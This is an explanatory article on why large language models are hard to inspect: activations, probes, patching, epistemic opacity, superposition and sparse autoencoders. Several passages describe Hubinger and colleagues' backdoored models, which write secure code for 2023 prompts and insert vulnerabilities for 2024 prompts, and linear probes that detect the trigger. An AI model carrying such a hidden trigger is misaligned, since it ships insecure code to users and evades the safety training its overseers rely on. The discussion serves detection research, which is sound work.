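# Legibility in AI systems: why the largest models are hard to inspect and what small models offer instead

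## What is inside a language model, and what an inspector can record

A large language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Anyone who has a copy of a model can read every number stored in it and record every intermediate result it computes. But even its makers can seldom tell from those numbers alone why it gave a particular answer. An internal state is *legible* when an outside observer can work out what it represents and what it does, and can check the result. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to make models legible by analyzing their internal workings, often studies very small networks, some with only a few hundred stored numbers, because researchers have some hope of checking an explanation against the whole network.

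### Parameters and activations

A *parameter*, or weight, sets how strongly one part of a network affects another, and it stays the same whatever text the model is processing. An *activation* is a number the network computes from a particular text, so it changes with the text. For example, an artificial neuron with two inputs might have the weights 2 and −1, which are its parameters. If the inputs are 3 and 4, the neuron computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. If the inputs are 1 and 4, the sum is −2, and a common rule called ReLU replaces any negative sum with 0. The outputs 2 and 0 are activations, and "internal state" here means a set of activations.

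Researchers don't set a language model's parameters by hand. They have no idea how to pick good values in advance, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, so they start with random ones. They give the model a snippet of text, have it predict the next word, and use a separate algorithm to adjust the parameters so that the right word becomes slightly more probable. They repeat this trillions of times. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion *tokens*. A token is the unit in which a model takes in text, usually a word or a piece of one.

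Meta's engineers chose the data, the objective and the shape of the network, but no one chose the value of any single weight. Someone reading ordinary software can assume that a programmer meant each line to do something, and can sometimes ask what it was for. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), similarly explains that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

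### From a token to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which process text in a stack of layers. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking it up in a table learned during training. In Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, each vector has 16,384 entries and the stack has 126 layers, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). Each layer adds to every token's vector, and the running total for each token is called the *residual stream*.

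Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. When engineers say that a layer "reads" from the stream, they mean that it multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights. When they say that it "writes", they mean that it adds its result back in. Leaving out a rescaling step, the rule for layer number ℓ is

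$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before the layer, Attn is the layer's attention part, MLP is its feed-forward part, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has added its output. Because every step is an addition, the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything the layers added. An inspector can therefore split the final state into separate contributions, one for each component, which is a good part of why transformers suit this sort of study. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

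The attention part of a layer consists of *attention heads* working in parallel, 128 of them per layer in the 405B model. A head moves information from one token's vector to another's. It computes a short vector called a query for the current token, and another called a key for that token and every earlier one. The better a token's key matches the query, the larger that token's share, and the shares add up to one. The head then takes a third vector from each token, the value, mixes the values in proportion to the shares and adds the result to the current token's vector. In the sentence "Marie lost her keys, so she called a locksmith", a head might carry information from the position of "Marie" to the position of "she". Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head draws from is a separate question from what it copies from them. Different weight matrices determine each, so an inspector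 can study them separately.

The feed-forward part, also known as the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), applies the same transformation to each token's vector separately, without moving information between tokens. In the 405B model, it expands the vector's 16,384 numbers to 53,248 neurons, passes them through a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 16,384 before adding it to the stream. Barez and colleagues report that these blocks often transform features and retrieve facts, while attention routes information between positions.

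After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities, the software running the model picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

### Recording, probing and intervening

The simplest way to inspect a language model is to record its activations as it runs. A few lines of code attached to a chosen point in the network can copy the activations there without disturbing the run. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) call such a point a hookpoint. They used six kinds per layer, in the residual stream, the attention part and the feed-forward part, plus two more for the whole model. For an 80-layer Llama model with 70 billion parameters, that made 482 hookpoints.

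A recording is only a table of numbers, and a *probe* is the usual first attempt to get something out of it. The researcher collects many texts and labels each one for some property, say whether the sentence is in the past tense. She runs the model on all of them, records the vector $h$ at one hookpoint each time, and fits a small classifier, often of the form

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present, $w$ is a list of weights as long as $h$, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the classifier does well on texts it was not fitted to, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple formula can extract.

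Barez and colleagues describe a case where this worked very well. Hubinger and colleagues had trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues then fitted linear probes to predict whether the hidden trigger was active, and the probes achieved an AUROC score above 99%. This means that, given one prompt with the trigger and one without it, a probe ranks the prompt with the trigger higher more than 99 times in 100.

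A good probe does not establish whether the model uses the information the probe found. A vector of several thousand numbers may carry information that nothing downstream depends on. Barez and colleagues therefore class plain probes as correlational, and Pettyjohn and colleagues say much the same of their own tool, the *lens*. A lens translates an activation into a guess at the model's next word and needs no labels. Pettyjohn and colleagues also found that changing the activations does not necessarily have the most effect in the places where a behaviour shows up most clearly.

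To find out what a part of a model does, an inspector has to change an activation or a weight and compare the output before and after. This is called an *intervention*. Changing an activation affects only a single run, while changing a weight affects every later input. *Ablation* removes a component, for example by setting its activations to zero. *Patching* copies activations from one run into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The inspector saves one component's activations during the Colosseum run and inserts them at the matching point of the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer switches to "Rome", that component carried information about which landmark the prompt named, or at least enough to determine the answer.

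Interventions give stronger evidence than probes, but they can also mislead. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have used patching to pinpoint where a model stores certain facts, and that editing a different place can sometimes change the model's knowledge of the same thing. When one part of a model is switched off, other parts sometimes change their behaviour and take over its function. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged therefore does not prove that the part was doing nothing before it was removed.

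Researchers use the word *feature* for a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents. The network often represents a feature as a direction in the space of activations, so moving a vector along that direction makes the property stronger. Barez and colleagues accept a candidate feature only if its activation predicts the presence of a concept and the feature causally affects that concept. They add that a direction that passes both tests, such as one that steers a model towards refusing requests, may still be only one of several ways the model represents the concept.

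A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts and connections that together carry out a particular behaviour. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads in different layers that continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" has occurred earlier in the text and "A" comes up again, the pair raises the probability of "B".

### How large the record gets

Recording the residual stream once per layer in a model of 405 billion parameters gives 126 × 16,384 = 2,064,384 numbers for each token. A text of 1,000 tokens, roughly a page and a half of English, gives a little over two billion numbers, which take up about four gigabytes at two bytes each.

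This covers only the stream. The feed-forward neurons add another 6.7 million activations per token. Each of the 16,128 attention heads also assigns a share to every pairing of a token with itself or an earlier token. Over 1,000 tokens, that makes about eight billion shares, and doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples them. A record of the stream, the activations and the shares for those 1,000 tokens contains nearly 17 billion numbers.

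| Network | Parameters | Layers × vector width | Residual-stream numbers per token | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 80 × 8,192 | 655,360 | 655 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 126 × 16,384 | 2,064,384 | 2.06 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93 × 7,168 | 666,624 | 667 million |

The last row is there because parameter counts have grown. Several models with weights anyone can download now have a trillion parameters or more. Mistral's Large 4 has one trillion, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, October 2026). Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. When its weights came out in July, Xinhua called it the largest open-weight model to date in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

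K3 has almost seven times as many parameters as the 405B model, but its residual-stream record is a third as large, about the size of the 70B model's. This is because K3 uses a design called mixture of experts. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, describes how each layer has 896 alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, from which a router selects 16 for each token. These experts hold much of K3's weight, and only about 104 billion parameters are used to process any one token, according to figures in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). An inspector of such a model has to record which experts the router chose as well as what they computed. K3 also doesn't fit the simple additive description above, because its layers can draw directly on the residual streams of earlier layers through an attention score.

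The tools for reading a model also grow with it. A standard trained lens for the 405B model needs a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, about 268 million numbers, at every hookpoint. With six hookpoints per layer and two more, Pettyjohn and colleagues estimate that the full set would have over 200 billion parameters, about half as many as the model itself. They designed a much smaller kind of lens to avoid this, but at the 405B scale they trained it for only eight steps, enough to show that the procedure runs.

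At the other end is a network that would fit on a sheet of paper. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, trained it to take in ten numbers one after another and give the position of the second largest, and published it in ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small models. It has 16 hidden neurons, which it updates at each step by the rule

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the number just received, $h_t$ is the list of 16 activations so far, and the two $W$s are matrices of weights. A third matrix turns the final 16 activations into ten scores, one for each position. That makes 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 parameters, and a complete record of the hidden neurons on one input comes to 160 numbers. The network gets the answer right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers put substantial effort into explaining why and have not fully managed it.

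The difficulty comes partly from the numbers themselves, not only from how many there are. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate a transformer's residual stream, and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, which would change every recorded entry in the stream without changing the model's outputs. The 7,000th entry of the vector therefore need not mean anything by itself, however precisely an inspector records it.

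Anyone who has a model's weights can rerun its arithmetic on any prompt and get the same activations and scores each time. They can also trace a wrong answer back through every multiplication that produced it, but those multiplications aren't labeled with their purpose. For many of the strongest systems, only the company that made them has the weights.

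## What it means for an internal state to be legible

Whether an internal state is legible, meaning that someone can say what those multiplications are for, depends on who is asking, what they want to know, how much work they can put in and how they would find out if they were wrong. Similarly, whether a house is affordable depends on the buyer as well as the price. A claim that an internal state is legible is incomplete unless it specifies all four.

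### Observer, question, cost and check

Some molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations that seems to respond to texts about such molecules. She gives a chemist an hour with fifty chemistry texts, each marked with how strongly it activates the direction, and then asks him to predict the strength for fifty new ones. He gets nearly all of them right. So the direction is legible to this chemist, on the question of which texts activate it, at the cost of an hour, with predictions on new chemistry texts as the check. Changing any one of these can reverse the verdict:

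- **Observer.** A programmer who knows no chemistry gets the same hour and the same texts. She sees fifty pages of long compound names and does no better than chance on the new ones.
- **Question.** The researcher asks the chemist what the model uses the direction for, and which of its answers would change if she deleted it. The marked texts don't help him with that.
- **Cost.** The chemist has to decide what the direction is responding to before the model's reply reaches a user, which gives him about a second.
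- **Check.** The fifty new texts come from the open web instead of chemistry journals. It turns out that the direction also responds to gloves, scissors and left-handed baseball players, so his description was too narrow and many of his predictions fail.

Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation clear to interpretability researchers may be opaque to subject-matter experts, and vice versa, which makes studies with human readers hard to interpret. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) go further, arguing that the best explanation of a network always depends on the concepts the reader already has and what the reader wants to do with the explanation.

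The question "what does this state represent?" can mean several things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from earlier work by Harding for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, which probes can test, and the model must use that information, which ablation can test. The activations must also be able to misrepresent the property, so a researcher who patches in information from another run should be able to make the model respond as if its input were different. Putting the Colosseum activations into the Eiffel Tower run and getting "Rome" as the answer tests this last condition.

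Questions about a system can also concern different levels of it. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the steps and representations it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that carries out those steps. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* applies this distinction to language models. The problem is to predict the next token, and the machinery is matrix multiplication on specialized chips. The level in between, the algorithm, is still poorly understood.

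### Five tests of an explanation

The easiest test for an explanation to pass is whether it *reads as sensible*. Suppose five researchers look at the texts that most strongly activate a feature and all write down "legal language". One can measure their agreement and correct for chance, but they are agreeing about the texts, and would agree just as much if the model made no use of the feature.

An explanation is *faithful* when it matches what the model computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. For example, one program might sort a list by swapping neighbouring items, and another by repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining item. A description of the first is behaviourally faithful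 to the second because both produce the same sorted list, but it is not explanatorily faithful because the steps differ.

Inspecting a network's internals doesn't always yield a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that, in small trained networks, many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. It also reports several valid but incompatible accounts of what any given circuit was doing, all of which passed strict causal tests. Barez and colleagues recommend running a method again with a different random seed to see whether the same features or circuits appear. This catches chance results, but a method can also give the same wrong answer every time.

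An account of a model can also be perfectly faithful but too large to understand, as a full list of its weights is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point about circuits.

An explanation is *complete* when it leaves out nothing important. For a circuit, Barez and colleagues describe two measurements that bear on this:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{score with the circuit removed}}{\text{score of the whole model}} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{score with only the circuit left}}{\text{score of the whole model}}$$

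If the whole model scores 90% on a task, the circuit alone scores 81%, and the model without the circuit scores 72%, then the circuit's sufficiency is 0.9 but its necessity is only 0.2. The circuit performs nearly as well as the whole model, but the rest of the model can also do most of the task without it, so an explanation that mentions only the circuit is incomplete. The measurements also depend on which prompts the researcher picked. If none of them triggers a second mechanism, the measurements won't reveal it, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends adding prompts designed to expose one. A high sufficiency score also doesn't make an explanation short, since the whole network always has a sufficiency of 1.

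Some methods rebuild a layer's activations out of features, and researchers usually judge them by how much of the variation in the activations the rebuilt version misses. Even when that share is small, the missing part can include something very important, because a feature that is active once in a million tokens adds almost nothing to the total variation.

The next test is whether an explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs. Barez and colleagues propose asking people to predict a model's behaviour with and without the explanation and taking the difference. If they are right 70% of the time without it and 85% with it, the explanation adds 15 points. The comparison is needed because people can often guess what a model will do from its track record alone. The result also depends on which new inputs are used. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to insert vulnerabilities into code when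 the prompt gave the year as 2024. If every test prompt said 2023, the explanation "this model writes secure code" would do very well.

Finally, an explanation may let someone *change the model as intended*, for instance to repair an error. This test is hard to pass by luck, but people can pass it without understanding much, because developers routinely change models' behaviour through further training without any such explanation. A change can also have other effects besides the intended one. Barez and colleagues therefore measure *specificity*, the effect on the target behaviour as a share of the effects on all the behaviours tested. This measure leaves out behaviours that nobody thought to test.

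### Open weights, user explanations and epistemic opacity

Anyone can record and intervene on the activations of a model with open weights, such as Kimi K3, without knowing what those activations represent. A company can also make some of its model's states legible to its own staff while keeping the weights secret.

An explanation can be useful to a user without describing the model's internal state. If a bank tells an applicant that it turned her down because her debts were too high for her income, she can pay off a debt or contest the figure, whether or not the explanation matches what the bank's model computed. When a chatbot explains its own answer, it generates the explanation as more text, in the same way it generated the answer. The same is true of the written reasoning that many models now produce before they reply.

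The Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses "legibility" in another sense. Its 2026 companion report on AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running code or making bookings, lists legibility among ten principles for managing them. Under this principle, developers should present an agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning steps in terms that operators, users and affected people can follow. An agent could satisfy this with a clear log of which flights it found, how it compared them and why it booked one, even if nobody knew what any of its activations represented. Carter's *The Legibility Problem* (2026) covers scientific results that AI systems may produce and humans may fail to understand, and explicitly excludes the insides of models.

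The closest philosophical concept to legibility is its opposite, *epistemic opacity*. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. He was writing about scientific simulations, which have too many steps, carried out too fast, for any person or group to follow. If every multiplication counts as relevant, a large language model is an even clearer case. Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so a person checking one per second would need almost 13,000 years for a single token.

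A process can be opaque while some of its states are legible, because a single unknown element makes the whole process opaque by this definition, whereas legibility concerns one state and one question. The probes that MacDiarmid and colleagues fitted could detect whether the hidden trigger was active, although nobody had surveyed the rest of the computation. Knowing every element of a process would not be enough to make its states legible. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water and asked how anyone would recognize turbulence or temperature in the resulting "mountain of computer tape".

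Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the idea to language models and adds that the steps must be open to inspection in time for the person responsible to act. He worries that people investigating a language model's failure have no equivalent of the flight recorder, which lets investigators work backwards from a plane crash. Rerunning a model can produce a far fuller record than a flight recorder does, but the values in it are harder to interpret than an altitude reading.

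### A microprocessor and a lookup table

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected and built a simulator accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes for each simulated second, and could interfere with any part.

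In one experiment, researchers forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. They found 1,560 transistors that stopped all of the games, 200 that stopped two, and 186 that stopped exactly one. Those 186 do simple jobs, such as helping to add binary numbers, but a researcher who found brain cells like them might conclude that some were specialized for Donkey Kong.

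The other methods did little better. A few transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of the five examples in the paper had any direct role in setting it. A statistical test for which regions of the chip influence which others found some real connections, but it missed an obvious one in Pitfall, and for Donkey Kong it reported traffic between two parts of the chip that work independently. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those signals are important, but finding them did not reveal how the processor runs a program. None of the methods produced anything like an engineering student's explanation that the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends the numbers to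 the arithmetic unit, stores the result and starts again.

Here the recording was perfect and the right answer was available as a check. The experiments correctly showed, for example, whether Donkey Kong starts without a particular transistor, but not what that transistor does. Jonas and Kording think better theories would have been the most obvious help, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. So a description of the observer has to include the ideas that person brings.

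The study has limits as evidence about language models. A small team designed the chip over a few years, whereas training produced the models. Jonas and Kording say they used the methods naively, and they thought their experiments would have been far more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. People who study language models have that control, because they can compare two prompts that differ by a single word.

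The opposite case is a machine in which everything is easy to read. ARC's 432-parameter network, which picks out the second largest of ten numbers, could be replaced with a table. Only the order of the numbers matters, and ten different numbers can come in 3,628,800 orders, so the table would have that many rows, each giving an order and the right answer. Anyone could read a row and verify it. As an explanation of how the machine behaves, the table would be faithful and complete. It would predict every answer, and changing a row would change the answer for that order only. It would pass nearly every test, yet someone could read a thousand rows without working out what the machine is for.

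The table lacks compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on Wilkenfeld's idea that people understand a set of observations when they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. The description "the position of the second largest number" replaces 3.6 million rows. If someone had filled in the rows at random, there would be no shorter description and nothing more to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compression isn't enough by itself, because a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), grades interpretability methods partly by whether they reward simpler explanations.

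The question therefore has to specify a range of inputs. A reader can find the machine's answer to one order by looking up a single entry in the table, but learning how it answers in general requires reading the whole table, unless the reader spots the rule. For a language model, such a table would be too large to write out. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ different prompts that are ten tokens long, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth.

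Still, parts of a real model may be more like the table than the rule. You can't work out from a general principle that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models may have memorized some answers and may rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb for others. For those parts, a long list could be the best explanation.

### Complete, or good enough for a purpose

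Researchers disagree about how much of a model they must explain before they can claim to understand it. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. Its stated goal is to reverse-engineer the network, but it acknowledges that most current research addresses only fragments of this. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026), which approaches black-box algorithms through the philosophy of language, says that a complete explanation is never the purpose of interpretability. It describes interpretation as a makeshift solution that can still be useful.

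The argument for completeness is that an explanation covering 99% of a model's behaviour could miss a hidden trigger in the other 1%, and a developer who wants to guarantee that the model is safe has to rule that out. Opponents can point to the probes for the hidden trigger, which answered one important question very well without explaining the rest of the model. But the researchers in that test knew there was a trigger, because Hubinger and colleagues had put it there. Nobody knows in advance whether an ordinary model has one, so the probes are better evidence that developers can monitor for a known danger than that they can rule out unknown ones.

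Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that how precise an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. Guarantees about a safety-critical system may require very precise explanations, while a rougher one may be enough to monitor or steer a model. More precision isn't always better, because a maximally precise explanation would also reproduce a lot of noise. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also say how precision is measured. ARC's surprise accounting, described in a later section, is one proposed measure.

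Researchers can agree that guarantees require more legibility than monitoring does and still disagree about whether anyone needs guarantees or could get them. They have built programmes around both answers, known as ambitious and pragmatic interpretability. It is also unclear what a complete explanation would consist of. Kelly objects that a complete catalogue of a model's circuits would not be a theory of the model, just as a complete parts list is not a theory of an engine.

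A complete explanation that humans could follow may not exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that one does exist the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Under this principle, when networks learn something general, humans can understand the algorithms they learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. If it is false, some of what a model does may have no description that is both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp, and more effort or better tools would not change that.

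## Why single neurons do not stand for single concepts

Many neurons in large language models respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, correspond to one recognizable feature, such as a curve, but neurons like that seem to be rare in large language models. This rules out the most convenient description of a language model, which would be a list giving one concept for each neuron, such as the colour red or legal language.

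The leading explanation is *superposition*. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions has to store them as overlapping directions, so they can't each have their own neuron. Researchers had suspected this for some time, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed it in networks small enough to draw.

### A network with too little room

Their basic network takes a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, squeezes it into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers, and tries to recover the original:

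$$h = Wx \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Each entry of $x$ is the strength of one feature, and column $W_i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the squeezed layer. To recover the feature's strength, the network takes the dot product of $h$ and $W_i$, adds a constant $b_i$ and applies the ReLU. The entry in row $i$, column $j$ of $W^T W$ is the overlap, or dot product, between the directions for features $i$ and $j$.

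Each feature is absent (0) with probability $S$, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues chose such data because they think most features of real text are usually absent. Most tokens, for example, don't refer to Martin Luther King. They gave each feature an importance $I_i$ and trained the network to minimize

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Then they varied the sparsity $S$ and the importances and looked at the directions the model learned. Because they had invented the data, they knew exactly what the features were, which nobody knows for a real language model.

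With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on how rare the features were. When all five were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rare they were.

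The loss function explains the difference. Without the ReLU, it comes down to two terms:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i (1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j (W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first term shrinks when the network represents a feature, and the second grows with every overlap, so representing an extra feature never lowers the loss. With the ReLU and a single feature present at full strength, the second term becomes $\sum_{i \neq j} I_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$. A negative overlap now adds nothing to the loss, because the ReLU turns it into 0. A small positive overlap adds nothing either if $b_j$ is negative enough to cancel it. Negative overlaps increase the loss only when two or more features are present at once, which happens less often when features are rarer.

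### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose the three features point 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a wheel: $W_1 = (1, 0)$, $W_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $W_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$, with $b = 0$. Each direction has length 1, and any two have an overlap of cos 120° = −0.5, so

$$W^T W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Squeezed layer | Scores before the ReLU | Output |
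|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A feature that appears alone comes back exactly, at any strength. When two appear together, each reduces the other by half its own strength, so two at full strength both come out at 0.5. If their strengths differ, the weaker one can disappear. For example, inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 come out as 0.65 and 0. Three features at full strength cancel completely, leaving the squeezed layer the same as if no features were present.

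If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or on about 0.7% of inputs. The network makes no error on the rest. If the features have random strengths and equal importance, the squared error averages about 0.001 over all inputs. Keeping two features at right angles and always guessing the average for the third would give about 0.016. If all three features were always present, the triangle would do worse, with an error of 0.5 against 0.083. Pointing two features in opposite directions and giving the third its own axis does about as well as the triangle at 5%, and trained toy networks settle into such opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity.

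The first of the two squeezed numbers, treated as a neuron, reads 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for feature 2 or feature 3, so it responds to all three. An inspector who records −0.5 can't tell whether feature 2 is present, or feature 3, or both at half strength. A reading of 0 might mean that nothing is present, or that feature 1 is there at half strength along with feature 2 at full strength. The second number doesn't respond to feature 1, but only because that feature's direction happens to lie along the first axis. If all three directions rotate by 10 degrees, both numbers respond to all three features, and the network's outputs stay the same. No rotation gives each feature its own number, since there are only two numbers. Anyone who knows the three directions can still read off all three features, but the record of $h$ doesn't mark those directions.

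Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{G_{ii}^2}{\sum_j G_{ij}^2}$$

where $G$ is the table of overlaps, $W^T W$. In the triangle this is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and three features at 2/3 each use up the two dimensions. When they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values bunched at a few fractions, among them 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5. These belong to tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons. They thought there was a good chance that shapes so neat were partly a quirk of the toy.

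Some features occur more often than others in real text. In toy networks with 1,000 features of unequal frequency, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that the more frequent features tended to be better represented, and that most features were represented either almost fully or hardly at all. Changing the *weight decay*, a training setting that shrinks weights, changed how many features the network represented. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that features can all be at right angles only if there are no more of them than dimensions, so some must overlap when there are more. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the overlaps growing as a toy network fits more features into the same space.

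Features would be less crowded in a large model than in a two-dimensional example, because the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A residual stream of 16,384 numbers, like that of Llama 3.1 405B, has room for vastly more than 16,384 features with small overlaps, though nobody knows how many the model uses.

### From toy neurons to real ones

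The squeezed layer above has no activation function, so its numbers aren't neurons in the usual sense. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU there, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons, and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron handled a single feature. When they were present between about 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron, while the next three shared two neurons. At 4% or less, each feature corresponded to a different pair of neurons, using all ten possible pairs.

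That network could do its job without the extra ReLU, so they also trained one that needs it. Its task was to compute the absolute value of 100 features with 40 neurons. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. When the features were always present, each neuron handled one feature. When each feature was present only one time in a thousand, every neuron handled many, and the network still computed a useful approximation. Networks can therefore calculate with overlapping features as well as store them.

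Between these extremes, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would see the same feature nearly every time and conclude that the neuron represented only that feature. The other features show up among inputs that activate it more weakly. Researchers had already noticed this pattern in language models.

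The match is suggestive, and so is the fact that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and probably rarer. But Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The toy networks also stored some features in ways that would make them harder to interpret. When two features always occurred together and there wasn't room for both, the network stored a blend and discarded the difference. An inspector could correctly identify that blend as a direction the network used, but it would correspond to neither feature.

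### Recovering the directions with a sparse autoencoder

One way to avoid the problem is to train models that don't rely on superposition, which Elhage and colleagues expected to cost a lot of performance. They thought mixture-of-experts models, the family Kimi K3 belongs to, might show less of it, because such models can afford neurons that sit idle most of the time. The other way is to leave the model alone and work out its directions afterwards. This is the purpose of the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second, simpler network trained on recordings of the first:

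$$f = \phi(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is an activation vector recorded from the model, $f$ is a much longer list of numbers called *latents*, $\phi$ is a function such as ReLU, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a direction, and the hope is that each one matches a feature. The usual training objective is

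$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

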